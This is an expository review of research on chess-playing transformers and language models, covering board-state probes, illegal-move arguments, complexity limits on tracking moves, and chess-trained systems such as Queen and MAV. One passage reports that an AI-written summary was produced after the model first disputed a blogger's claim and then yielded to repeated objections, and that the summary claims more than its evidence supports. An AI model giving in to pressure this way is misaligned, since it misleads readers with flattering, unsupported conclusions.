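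Before training a chess network, researchers removed every position that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on the removed positions and on stranger ones, some of them from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The most extreme set gave White up to four rooks and fifteen knights against a lone king.

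| Test set | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's moves were legal far more often than they were good. With fifty legal moves available, random choice would match Stockfish about 2 per cent of the time, so the network's play in the most extreme set may have been close to random. The low figure for Chess960 is less worrying, because many first moves are about equally good. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces (pieces shielding their own king from attack).

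The model could also play whole games from unfamiliar starts. Its Lichess rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, where 99.4 per cent of its moves in tournament games were legal. But against five weak settings of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and so play less well in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way from any start. If so, human players share part of language models' apparent weakness in unfamiliar positions.

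The conference version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026), describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited. This counts against a suggestion in the first version of the study by Pleiss and colleagues that current network designs have a basic difficulty with unfamiliar positions. A transformer far smaller than GPT-5 or Claude can apply the rules to boards it has never seen, at least when it has trained on hundreds of millions of positions in the test's exact format. The scattered positions would still be harder for it because they contain many checks, whereas White can never be in check in the set with many knights and rooks, since Black has only a king.

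## Keeping track of the board: what models represent and where they lose it

When a model attempts an illegal move, such as moving a bishop through a pawn, its record of the position may be wrong. It may also have an accurate record and misapply the rules, or work out a legal move and then write a different one. The moves alone often don't show which of these happened, so researchers have looked inside small networks at the activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer.

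### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues published the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2023. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes it and extends it to chess.

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. They gave it no rules and no board, yet it learned to make legal moves. They also trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to guess what was on each square from Othello-GPT's activations alone, and the probe recovered the position. When they changed the activations to match a slightly different position, Othello-GPT made moves that were legal in the new position.

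Their probe was non-linear, so it could do some computation of its own. Linear probes, which can't do this, failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got linear probes to work, and found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white.

These successes came from networks trained on random legal games, 16 million of them in Li's training set. The same methods gave poor results for a network trained on 132,921 games between people, so it was unclear whether a model that reads ordinary game records, as general language models do, would also learn to represent the board. Karvonen suspected that the network had seen too few human games, and chess players have put billions of theirs online.

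### Reading a square with a linear probe

Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games in plain text. Their only training task was to predict the next character. The larger network has 50 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-4. Its moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and it won 64 per cent of its games against Stockfish's lowest level. All 100 games in a sample had departed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network was not reciting games from its training data.

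At each character, each layer of the network produces 512 activations. To find out what is on c2, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a single score. It does this 13 times with different weights, once for an empty square and once for each of the twelve kinds of piece (six white and six black). A standard function called softmax then turns the 13 scores into probabilities:

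P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is the row of 512 activations and W is a 512 by 13 table of weights. If the only options were a white pawn, an empty square and a black pawn, with scores of 2, 0 and −1, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the probe would predict a white pawn.

Karvonen found the weights by training the probes on 10,000 games that the network had not seen, where a program could supply the true position after every move. The network itself did not change during this training. Each square has its own probe at each layer, with separate versions for White's and Black's turns. Karvonen then tested the probes on another 10,000 games:

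| Network | Squares correct | Same network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |

A weighted sum is too simple to replay a game from its moves, so a linear probe can recover the position only if the network has already computed most of it. Probes on the random networks, which serve as a check, still get about 75 per cent of squares right, probably because many squares are usually empty or usually hold the same piece. The other 25 points come from training.

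With 99.6 per cent accuracy per square, a probe would get all 64 squares right in only about 77 per cent of positions if its errors were independent (0.996^64). Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the network. A mistake about one square often does not affect whether the next move is legal, so the network can move legally far more often than the probes recover a perfect board.

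### Editing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Karvonen tested for this by removing pieces from the network's internal representation of the board and observing the effect on its moves.

Suppose the network is about to move White's pawn from c2 to c3. The probe's weights for "my pawn on c2" are a list of 512 numbers, one for each activation. Karvonen subtracted a multiple of that list from the activations, left the text of the game as it was, and had the network produce five new moves. If the network relies on this record when it moves, the new moves should be legal on a board without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the 16-layer network had these results:

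| Activations | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, most moves were illegal on the altered board, usually because the network moved the piece that was supposed to be missing. With the edit, 92 per cent were legal. The lower share of moves that were legal on the real board is just as informative, because some of the new moves were possible only if the piece had gone. In one case, a queen on d3 could move to c2 once the pawn there had disappeared. The edit was imprecise and also made the probe's reading of other pawns less clear, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

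Karvonen found that the network also estimates how good the players are. A probe could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on a random network. This estimate affects play. The 16-layer network won 69.6 per cent of games against Stockfish's lowest level from the normal starting position, but only 16.7 per cent when the game began with 20 random moves. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised its win rate in those randomised games to 43.2 per cent.

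Karvonen argues that a game with a random opening looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. Some of the poor play in unfamiliar positions may therefore come from imitating weak players rather than losing track of the board. Imitation is a less likely cause of the illegal moves that Pleiss and colleagues found in positions with scattered pieces, because weak players' recorded moves are legal too.

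### The argument from illegal moves

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes illegal moves as evidence that language models lack a robust world model, a stable internal record of the current situation that a system updates as events happen. The models can recite the rules of chess and were trained on far more games than any person has read, yet they still break the rules. Luke McShane similarly argues in The Spectator that their "mental model" of the world is deficient.

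*ChessBench*, Claude's summary of the ChessBench.ai tables, makes the strongest version of the claim that models lose track of the board, treating every illegal move as a moment when this has happened. It argues that the fault must lie in the models' architecture because they had plenty of data. It also claims that no competent human makes such moves, which is an exaggeration. The laws of chess set penalties for illegal moves because tournament players sometimes make them, though much less often than most language models.

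An illegal move doesn't show that a network has no record of the board. Karvonen's network made an illegal move about once in 500, but it had a mostly accurate record of the board that guided its play. An illegal move can come from a mistake in that record or in how the network uses it. Karvonen's network was an ordinary transformer, as was the one that Mészáros and colleagues trained to make legal moves on boards unlike any in its training data, so the architecture does not rule out learning the rules.

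Marcus's word "robust" sets a higher standard, and a network whose next moves are legal may not meet it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can predict valid next steps without distinguishing between different situations. In chess, for example, moving the pawn from a2 to a3 is legal in a huge number of positions, so a model that plays it correctly may represent very little of the rest of the board.

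Their tests compare whole sequences instead. Two move orders that reach the same position, such as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4, should allow the same continuations, while two that reach different positions should differ in at least some of them. Vafa and colleagues applied similar tests to a network trained on taxi routes in New York. It almost always gave a valid next turn, but its routes implied a map with streets that do not exist, and it handled detours badly. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) draws the lesson that researchers should test directly whether a model can recover the state, not only whether it predicts the next action.

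Karvonen's edits test more than next-move prediction, but they remove one piece at a time from fairly normal games. They don't show that the network's record of the board stays consistent across different move orders or in very strange games.

### Asking a model to write out the board

Outside researchers can't probe the leading commercial models this way because the companies don't give them access to the activations, so they can study only what the models write.

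One early method used only prompts to test which pieces a model represents on the board. A prompt in UCI notation can end mid-move, such as after the starting square "f1", and the destination the model adds indicates which piece it represents on f1. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) used such prompts to test small transformers trained on chess, and found that they could track the board if they had enough training games. With fewer games, giving them information about the board during training helped.

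General models did badly at first. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested several models on converting move lists into FEN codes. The codes from two models without special chess training were less than 10 per cent similar to the correct ones, while the paper's own chess-trained models did far better.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, propose scoring such answers by comparing the sequences of legal moves possible from the model's board with those possible from the real one. This is better than counting wrong squares, because a missing pawn and a missing queen each make one square wrong, but the missing queen changes many more of the possible moves. They also warn that although a model that writes the right board has very probably tracked the game, one that writes a wrong board may have tracked it too and made a mistake in the format.

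Recent reasoning models do much better. GPT-5 answered Wen and colleagues' structural questions almost perfectly, and these include tasks of this kind, though with short move lists. Whole games are harder. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes one game against each of the major models in 2025, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 completed theirs without inventing something about the position.

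By autumn 2026 the best models very rarely made illegal moves when they were given the position. On the ladder *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at medium effort had a legal-move rate of 99.8 per cent over 36 games, or about three illegal attempts if the games averaged 40 moves. The ladder supplies the position as a FEN code at every turn, so this rate shows that Argon can apply the rules to a given position, but not whether it can remember one.

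*A Harness for LLM Chess* describes a similar program, built by a hobbyist who thought models play badly mainly because they have to reconstruct the board from a conversation, as in blindfold chess. His program shows them the current board at every turn. Some moves were still so strange that he checked the logs to make sure the models had received the board. He took no measurements, but his experience suggests that supplying the board does not fix everything.

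### Human games and random games

Walker and Lyons tested board tracking without requiring any chess skill. They trained small networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move, including whose turn it is, the castling rights and the move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right. They then tested the networks on new human games and on games of random legal moves. Besides a transformer, they trained three recurrent networks, which keep a running state and update it after each move.

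The table gives the range of scores across the four kinds of network at the two largest sizes:

| Test games | 17–21 million parameters | 35–43 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 99.85–99.94% | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random games, cut to the same lengths | 92.51–98.06% | 96.60–99.03% |

At the larger size, the lowest score corresponds to about one wrong position in 2,000 on human games and about one in 29 on random games. The rules are the same in both, so the networks had partly learned what human games usually look like instead of how each move changes the board, which testing on human games alone would not have revealed.

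The scores fell much further on full-length random games, which are often longer than human games. The best network got about 80 per cent of positions right. One recurrent network dropped from 98.71 per cent on the shortened games to 61.19 per cent. Part of this drop may come from the move counters. Long random games reach move numbers that are rare in human play, and a network that puts every piece on the right square still gets the position wrong if it miscounts the moves.

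The transformer did clearly worse than the recurrent networks at about 3 and 8 million parameters, though it nearly caught up on human games at larger sizes. Complexity theory gives a reason why this task might be hard for transformers.

### Following one rook

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can process all the moves in a list at the same time, and each layer can combine results that the layer below computed for earlier moves. But results only pass upwards, so the top layer's result for move 10 cannot reach the bottom layer at move 11. The network therefore has the same number of steps to turn the list into a position, however long the list is.

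Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use chess to show why this may not be enough. Their board has a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Black moves first, and White only moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1:

```
a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1
c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1
```

| After Black's move | Rook | Queen from c8 |
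|---|---|---|
| (start) | a8 | c8 |
| a8a7 | a7 | c8 |
| c8c6 | a7 | c6 |
| a7c7 | c7 | c6 |
| c6a6 | c7 | a6 |
| c7c8 | c8 | a6 |
| a6a8 | c8 | a8 |

The rook and the queen have changed places. A reader of the list can tell that "c7c8" is a rook move only by tracing the piece on c7 back to a7 and then to a8.

A longer list can contain hundreds of such exchanges among the five pieces, and the final arrangement depends on every exchange and the order in which they occur. A light switch is much easier to track because its final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so a network can count the flips in any order, many at a time. For exchanges among five objects, nobody has found a shortcut that works in a fixed number of steps.

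In standard notation, the rook's moves are Ra7, Rc7 and Rc8, so a reader can find the rook by looking for the last move that starts with R. Merrill and colleagues therefore limit their result to UCI notation and note that standard notation may make tracking easier.

### The assumption behind the limit

The formal argument uses two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Besides the usual logic gates, these circuits can use gates that switch on when at least a set number of their inputs are on. NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates have only two inputs, but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of layers.

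Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. If tracking swaps among five objects is in TC⁰, then so is every problem in the class NC¹. Merrill and colleagues later proved that the same is true of tracking chess moves in UCI notation, because the moves can encode the swaps. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, no such transformer can correctly track UCI move lists of every length in a single pass.

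Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but nobody seems to have proved it. The major recent result in the area, VP ≠ VNP, concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 24 November 2026) that its proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

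Widespread belief in a conjecture is also weaker evidence for it than it used to be. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that an OpenAI proof in October overturned the exponential time hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other hardness results. The failure of that hypothesis doesn't imply that TC⁰ equals NC¹, but the limit on transformers would likewise disappear if someone found an unexpectedly shallow circuit for the five-object problem.

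Experiments support the limit without relying on the conjecture. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on a closely related problem about rearranging five objects. A one-layer recurrent network learned to solve it for sequences of every length they tried, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

The theory applies less to ordinary chess, because it concerns the worst case and move lists of unlimited length, whereas a typical game has about eighty half-moves and rarely contains long chains of exchanges. Karvonen's network tracked normal games well with 16 layers, far fewer than large language models have. The limit also can't explain illegal moves when the harness supplies a FEN code, as in the scattered positions or on the ladder, because the model doesn't have to follow the game's history. It is most relevant to a model that receives only a long UCI move list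 and has to answer immediately.

### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes before it answers can get around the limit. Every fragment of text it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the model can start the next step from an earlier result. In the example above, it could write "rook a7", then "rook c7", then "rook c8". Each update depends only on the last note and the next move, which is easy for a network of fixed depth. If a network with 80 layers writes at least one fragment for each of 80 half-moves, it has at least 6,400 layers of computation in sequence instead of 80.

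This makes exact tracking possible but does not guarantee it, because a wrong note can cause errors in every later step unless the model checks it.

### From 8 to 73 per cent

When a version of Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, its legal-move rate rose from 8 to 73 per cent. *ChessBench* presents this as the decisive evidence that models lose track of the board.

The summary does not give enough support for these figures. It cites ChessBench.ai's tables of coherence, ratings and accuracy, but no source for this comparison, and it does not state which version of Opus played, what the prompt contained or how many moves the test covered. Its origin is another reason for caution. The blogger who published it explains in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it after first disputing his claim and then giving in to repeated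 objections.

The 8 per cent figure is also far below other results for the same family of models. Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning has a legal-move rate of 95.0 per cent on the Lichess-anchored ladder. A model with a true rate of 8 per cent would hardly ever make three moves in a row without an illegal attempt. The test may have counted badly formatted answers as illegal, or the percentages may refer to whole games. If they were the shares of 40-move games without an illegal attempt, they would correspond to much more plausible rates of about 94 and 99 per cent per move.

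Even if the figures are right, they do not show what went wrong. To make a legal move from a game record, a model has to work out where the pieces are and then which moves the rules allow. Giving the model the list of legal moves spares it both steps. The list also reveals part of the position, since every move in UCI notation starts with the square of one of the player's own pieces.

A fuller experiment would vary the two kinds of help separately:

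| The model receives | It still has to |
|---|---|
| Moves so far | Reconstruct the position and derive the legal moves |
| Current position | Read the position and derive the legal moves |
| Moves so far and a list of legal moves | Choose from the list |
| Current position and a list of legal moves | Choose from the list |

The difference between the first two rows would show how much performance drops when the model has to remember the board, and the difference between the second and fourth would show how much it drops when the model has to work out the legal moves. The summary doesn't make clear which rows it compares. If Opus saw the current position at every turn, the comparison doesn't test its memory. The summary states that its evidence does not confirm that a lasting record of the board was what was missing, although its title and conclusion claim that it was.

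GPT-4o attempted many illegal moves on the ladder, where it had nothing to remember, which shows that working out the legal moves is hard in itself. It may have misread the FEN code or misapplied the rules.

Even with the list, Opus made illegal attempts on 27 per cent of its moves, if the figures count moves, although it could have avoided all of them by copying any entry. Losing track of the board cannot explain this failure, which Kolasani and colleagues also saw in some models.

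## Transformers trained for chess: from DeepMind's searchless player to Princeton's Queen

The transformer architecture does not itself prevent good chess. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a transformer on nothing but chess, and it plays at grandmaster level against people on Lichess. In October 2026 a group at Princeton joined a chess network to a language model, and the combined system plays nearly as well and gives reasons for its moves. Researchers who further trained ordinary language models on chess have had much weaker results.

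### Predicting an engine's verdict

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million Lichess games containing about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, they had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion training examples would have taken a single computer about 24 years to produce.

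Their largest network has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It receives a FEN code and one possible move, and it divides its prediction among 128 equal ranges of winning chances between 0 and 100 per cent. To choose a move, a separate program lists the legal moves, runs the network on each and calculates

value of a move = sum of (probability of each range × winning chance in that range)

The program then plays the move with the highest value. In a position with 30 legal moves, the network runs 30 times. The player is called searchless because it never examines the opponent's replies, so any lookahead has to happen inside the network's layers. In tests with smaller networks, all the same size, one with two layers solved 55 per cent of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81 per cent, while 32 layers brought no further gain.

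The largest network earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, compared with 66.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Its training data contained only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions, so it can't have solved most of the puzzles by recalling the position.

Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated 2299, almost 600 points below its rating against humans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games where a program would play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Claims of grandmaster strength based on a single pool of opponents therefore call for caution.

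The player also needs outside help. A program supplies the legal moves and checks for repeated positions. In a won position, the network may rate many moves as equally good. It has no memory of its earlier plans, so it may keep moving without ever giving checkmate. When its top five moves all have winning chances above 99 per cent, Stockfish confirms this and chooses among them.

The network accepts only chess positions and moves and outputs only an estimate of winning chances, so it can't read a question or explain a move. It is a clear example of Chollet's point that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without giving it general ability.

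### What search adds

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a network closer to a language model. MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini models, but its training text covered only chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position, lists the legal moves with their winning chances and names the best one. It can therefore play a whole game without another program to track the board or supply the rules.

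MAV rarely breaks the rules, even in randomly generated positions that would never occur in normal play. In those positions, 99.6 per cent of the moves it chose were legal, and it updated the position correctly just as often. This agrees with what Mészáros and colleagues found with a smaller network.

Schultz and colleagues then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program builds a tree of possible continuations by running repeated simulations. In each simulation, the program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined. MAV writes out that position and estimates its value, and the program uses the estimate to update the values of the moves that led there. The program controls the order of the search, but all the chess knowledge comes from MAV.

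| Player | Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| MAV | none | 2923 |
| MAV with external search | 100 | 2988 |
| MAV with external search | 500 | 3131 |
| MAV with external search | 2,000 | 3209 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | none | 2926 |
| Stockfish at its highest level | its own search | 3474 |

These ratings are on a scale for chess engines and can't be compared with Lichess ratings. They also don't account for speed, and MAV with search would be far too slow for the blitz games on which the scale is based. MAV was already very strong without search, but in the tournament that produced the estimates, searching with 2,000 simulations raised its rating by 340 points, which means an expected score of about 0.88 per game against the version without search.

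In internal search, MAV writes out a search tree as text before choosing a move, without using an outside program. The researchers taught it to do this by training it further on such trees. In one published example, MAV first ranked a losing or drawing move highest. After writing out the next step for its top three candidates, it switched to the only winning move. Its rating rose as it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two deep. Because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions, the researchers stopped these games once one side was 12 pawns ahead, so the ratings don't measure how well it finishes a game.

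MAV had two advantages over reasoning models that search in their chain of thought. It had learned to update the board almost perfectly, and it had been trained on search trees that Stockfish had annotated.

MAV can't hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to training a larger model on both games and ordinary language, but they did not try it.

### How Queen reads the board

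Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, instead combined two existing networks. SmolLM3 is a small general language model with three billion parameters and little or no special training in chess. The other network, from the engine Leela Chess Zero, has 240 million parameters. The combined model, Queen, has about four billion.

Leela's network is also a transformer, but it does not predict text. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which examined an earlier version, explains that the network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a fragment of text. Information can pass between any two squares, and the network outputs a probability for each legal move.

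Queen connects the layers of the two networks through a bridge of sixteen added blocks instead of using that output. As SmolLM3 writes each fragment of text, every block takes a weighted mixture of Leela's internal descriptions of the squares and adds it to SmolLM3's activations. SmolLM3 therefore never has to work out from a FEN code where the pieces stand.

At first the bridge carries nothing useful, because SmolLM3 has no way to interpret Leela's activations. Bhaskar and colleagues trained it with questions whose answers a program could generate and check, in four steps:

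1. Where are the pieces now?
2. Which moves, captures and checks are possible?
3. Where will the pieces be after a given sequence of up to eight moves?
4. Which moves, captures and checks will be possible then?

This stage changed only the bridge and some new symbols for pieces and squares, leaving both original networks fixed. The model then correctly answered 99.97 per cent of new questions of the third kind and 96.1 per cent of the fourth.

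The model had not yet been trained to choose and explain moves. To teach it this, the researchers paid $652 for explanations of 15,000 positions from GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, and kept the 8,602 that recommended a legal and reasonably good move. After training on these, the model was rated 1782.

### Learning from its own analysis

Seven further rounds of training raised the rating to 2697. In each round, the model analysed several hundred thousand positions and proposed three moves for each. It then analysed the three resulting positions, and another language model combined those analyses into one explanation of the original position. This explanation covered one step further ahead than the model's first analysis, so training on it taught the model to find in one attempt what had previously taken two steps.

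The researchers used Stockfish to supply a move when all three proposals were bad, and they discarded any new explanation whose main line Stockfish rated worse than the old one's. Queen plays without Stockfish, but part of its skill comes from an engine that was already far stronger than any person.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Queen with general models at high reasoning effort and with C1-4B, the chess-trained model that Tang also used for comparison. Each played 32 games against eight engine opponents. The last two columns give the share of positions in which the model's first move did not lower its winning chances by 10 percentage points or more:

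| Model | Rating | Tactical puzzles | Ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 73.6% |
| C1-4B | 514 | 43.2% | 38.8% |

The seemingly modest differences in ordinary positions add up over a game. If errors were independent, Queen would play 40 moves without such a mistake about 31 per cent of the time, and Sol would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

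Queen's rating is close to 2730, the median for grandmasters in Lichess blitz. But it is based on only 32 games, so it could be wrong by about 160 points in either direction. That margin may also explain why the rating fell from 2539 to 2434 between two training rounds. All of Queen's opponents were programs, and DeepMind's searchless network had very different ratings against programs and people. Queen is much stronger than the general models it was tested with, but its strength against human grandmasters is still uncertain.

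At high effort, Sol is rated 1587 on the Lichess-anchored ladder but 2071 in the Princeton games, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two scales have different anchors, and the prompts also differed. Bhaskar and colleagues asked for a detailed analysis, a main line and an evaluation as well as a move. Their games with Sol often cost more than $15 each, compared with a recorded cost of at least $1.20 on the ladder. Sol may therefore have done considerably more work per move in the Princeton games, though neither source reports enough to confirm it.

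### What the ablation proves

To find out which parts of Queen mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, a method called ablation. They did this before the seven rounds of improvement, so the proper comparison is with the early rating of 1782 and not with Queen's final 2697:

| Version | Rating | Sound first moves in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network, with the pieces listed in text | 514 | 9.7% |
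| With Leela's network, without the training questions | 514 | 1.3% |

C1-4B received a rating of 514 after losing all 32 games, so the figure is not a real measurement of its strength. The two reduced versions have the same rating with the same mark, so they presumably lost all their games too. Because the weakest opponent was rated 1978, the true ratings of all three could be well above or below 514.

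The puzzle scores are more informative. Without Leela's network, the language model rarely found a sound move, even though it had the same information about the board and was trained on the same questions. With Leela's network but without training on the questions, it did even worse, because it could not use what the network supplied. This second version shows that a system can contain excellent chess knowledge and still play terribly if the part that answers cannot use that knowledge.

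The ablation doesn't prove that a language model needs a separate chess network. MAV learned to play from text alone, though from far more chess data than the few thousand explanations used here. The researchers also didn't put the reduced versions through the later rounds, which might have improved them.

In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose the same move as Leela 46.2 per cent of the time and a move outside Leela's top five 14.7 per cent of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that Queen makes its own choices rather than copying Leela's preferred move and inventing a reason for it. But Queen is weaker than Leela's network, so some of the disagreement could come from reading Leela's activations imperfectly.

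Queen's explanations are less reliable than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess ideas and gave itself 3.61. A model may favour its own writing, but one published example supports Queen's low score. In it, Queen describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

### Teaching a general model by reward

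Most attempts to teach chess to a language model leave its design unchanged and train it further. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried reinforcement learning, which has worked so well for mathematics, on three open models with three to eight billion parameters. For each of 19,200 puzzle positions, a model wrote eight answers with its reasoning, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

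A simple reward gives one point for the correct move and nothing for any other. Two of the three models learned almost nothing from it, probably because they found the correct move too rarely. Hwang and colleagues therefore tried a graded reward, using DeepMind's searchless network to estimate the winning chances after each move. This usually worked better, but all the models stopped improving once they solved 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles. The researchers compare this with 66.5 per cent for a player rated about 1800, a figure that matches GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's score in the DeepMind study.

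Two models were first trained on about 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 and then wrote more thorough analyses. But reinforcement learning then improved their play no further than it had before, and one of them did worse.

The more basic problem seems to have been that the models understood little about chess. Before any chess training, the researchers gave them a position and one to five moves and asked for the FEN code for the resulting position. None of the six versions tested got any right. When the models had to pick the better of two moves, the best version was right 53.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. If the prompt did not list the legal moves, reinforcement learning taught the models nothing useful.

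Hwang and colleagues conclude that rewards can strengthen knowledge a model already has but can't supply what is missing. On this view, reinforcement learning works in mathematics because the models were already trained on so much of it. Queen's training fits this explanation well, since it began by teaching the skill that Hwang's models lacked. But Hwang's experiment was small, with 150 training steps over about 14 hours, and it can't show where a longer run or a larger model would have stopped improving.

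### Qwen3-8B in ChessArena

*ChessArena* went further with Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model first trained on about 12,000 texts about chess, such as forum discussions. It then learned to imitate some 21,000 answers from stronger language models, each answer ending in one of Stockfish's top three moves. Finally, it practised on 56,000 positions with reinforcement learning. The reward combined 0.1 for the correct format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three.

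| Version of Qwen3-8B | Rating, with a list of legal moves | Top-three moves, with the list | Legal moves, without the list | Top-three moves, without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1335 | 13.4% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| After imitation | 1612 | 23.4% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1776 | 40.2% | 87.6% | 20.2% |

The arena has its own rating pool, where the player that moves at random is rated 1524. The original Qwen3-8B was rated well below that, and the trained version had the highest rating of any model without a long reasoning phase. When *ChessArena* appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, none of the models had beaten Maia-1100, which is rated 2220 in this pool.

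Without the list, the trained model's rating dropped to 1472, just below the random mover, and all 16 of its games ended in a forfeit. It lost nine, after six moves on average, and won the other seven because its opponent forfeited first. The rules allow five retries. If 87.6 per cent of its attempts were legal and its errors independent, even five illegal attempts in a row would happen on only about one move in 34,000. The model must therefore have failed repeatedly in the same positions.

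Training on more positions did not improve it. It solved only 10.5 per cent of puzzles, up from 1.4 per cent. The team suspects that the model still depends on memorised patterns and may be too small for a fuller understanding. But Queen has only half as many parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies' findings on rewards differ. When the *ChessArena* team replaced their usual reward with one based on a move's rank among the legal moves, the model did much worse. But they used fewer positions for this test, and their usual reward already gave partial credit for legal moves, so the results don't directly contradict those of Hwang and colleagues.

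Training on far more chess data may help. Hwang and colleagues cite ChessLLM, a language model that other researchers trained on 20 billion tokens of complete games. It reached a rating of 1788 without search. Hwang's team warns that this kind of training can damage a model's ability to use ordinary language, so that it answers in fragments of chess notation.

### Testing for transfer out of chess

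DeepMind's networks can't be given a general reasoning test because they can't process written questions, and the experiments with Queen cover only chess. The models' strong play is evidence that transformers can learn chess very well, but not evidence of general ability. The direct test is to train a general language model on chess and measure whether it improves at other tasks.

The *ChessArena* team did this with six other benchmarks. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles in which a set of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench and CruxEval test programming, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The table gives the scores in per cent for four versions of Qwen3-8B, two of which learned mathematics by reinforcement learning:

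| Benchmark | Original | Full chess training | Mathematics only | Chess imitation, then mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 25.9 | 48.0 | 28.0 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 19.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 41.3 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 39.4 |
| CruxEval | 73.3 | 72.3 | 77.5 | 73.3 |
| DROP | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 84.1 |

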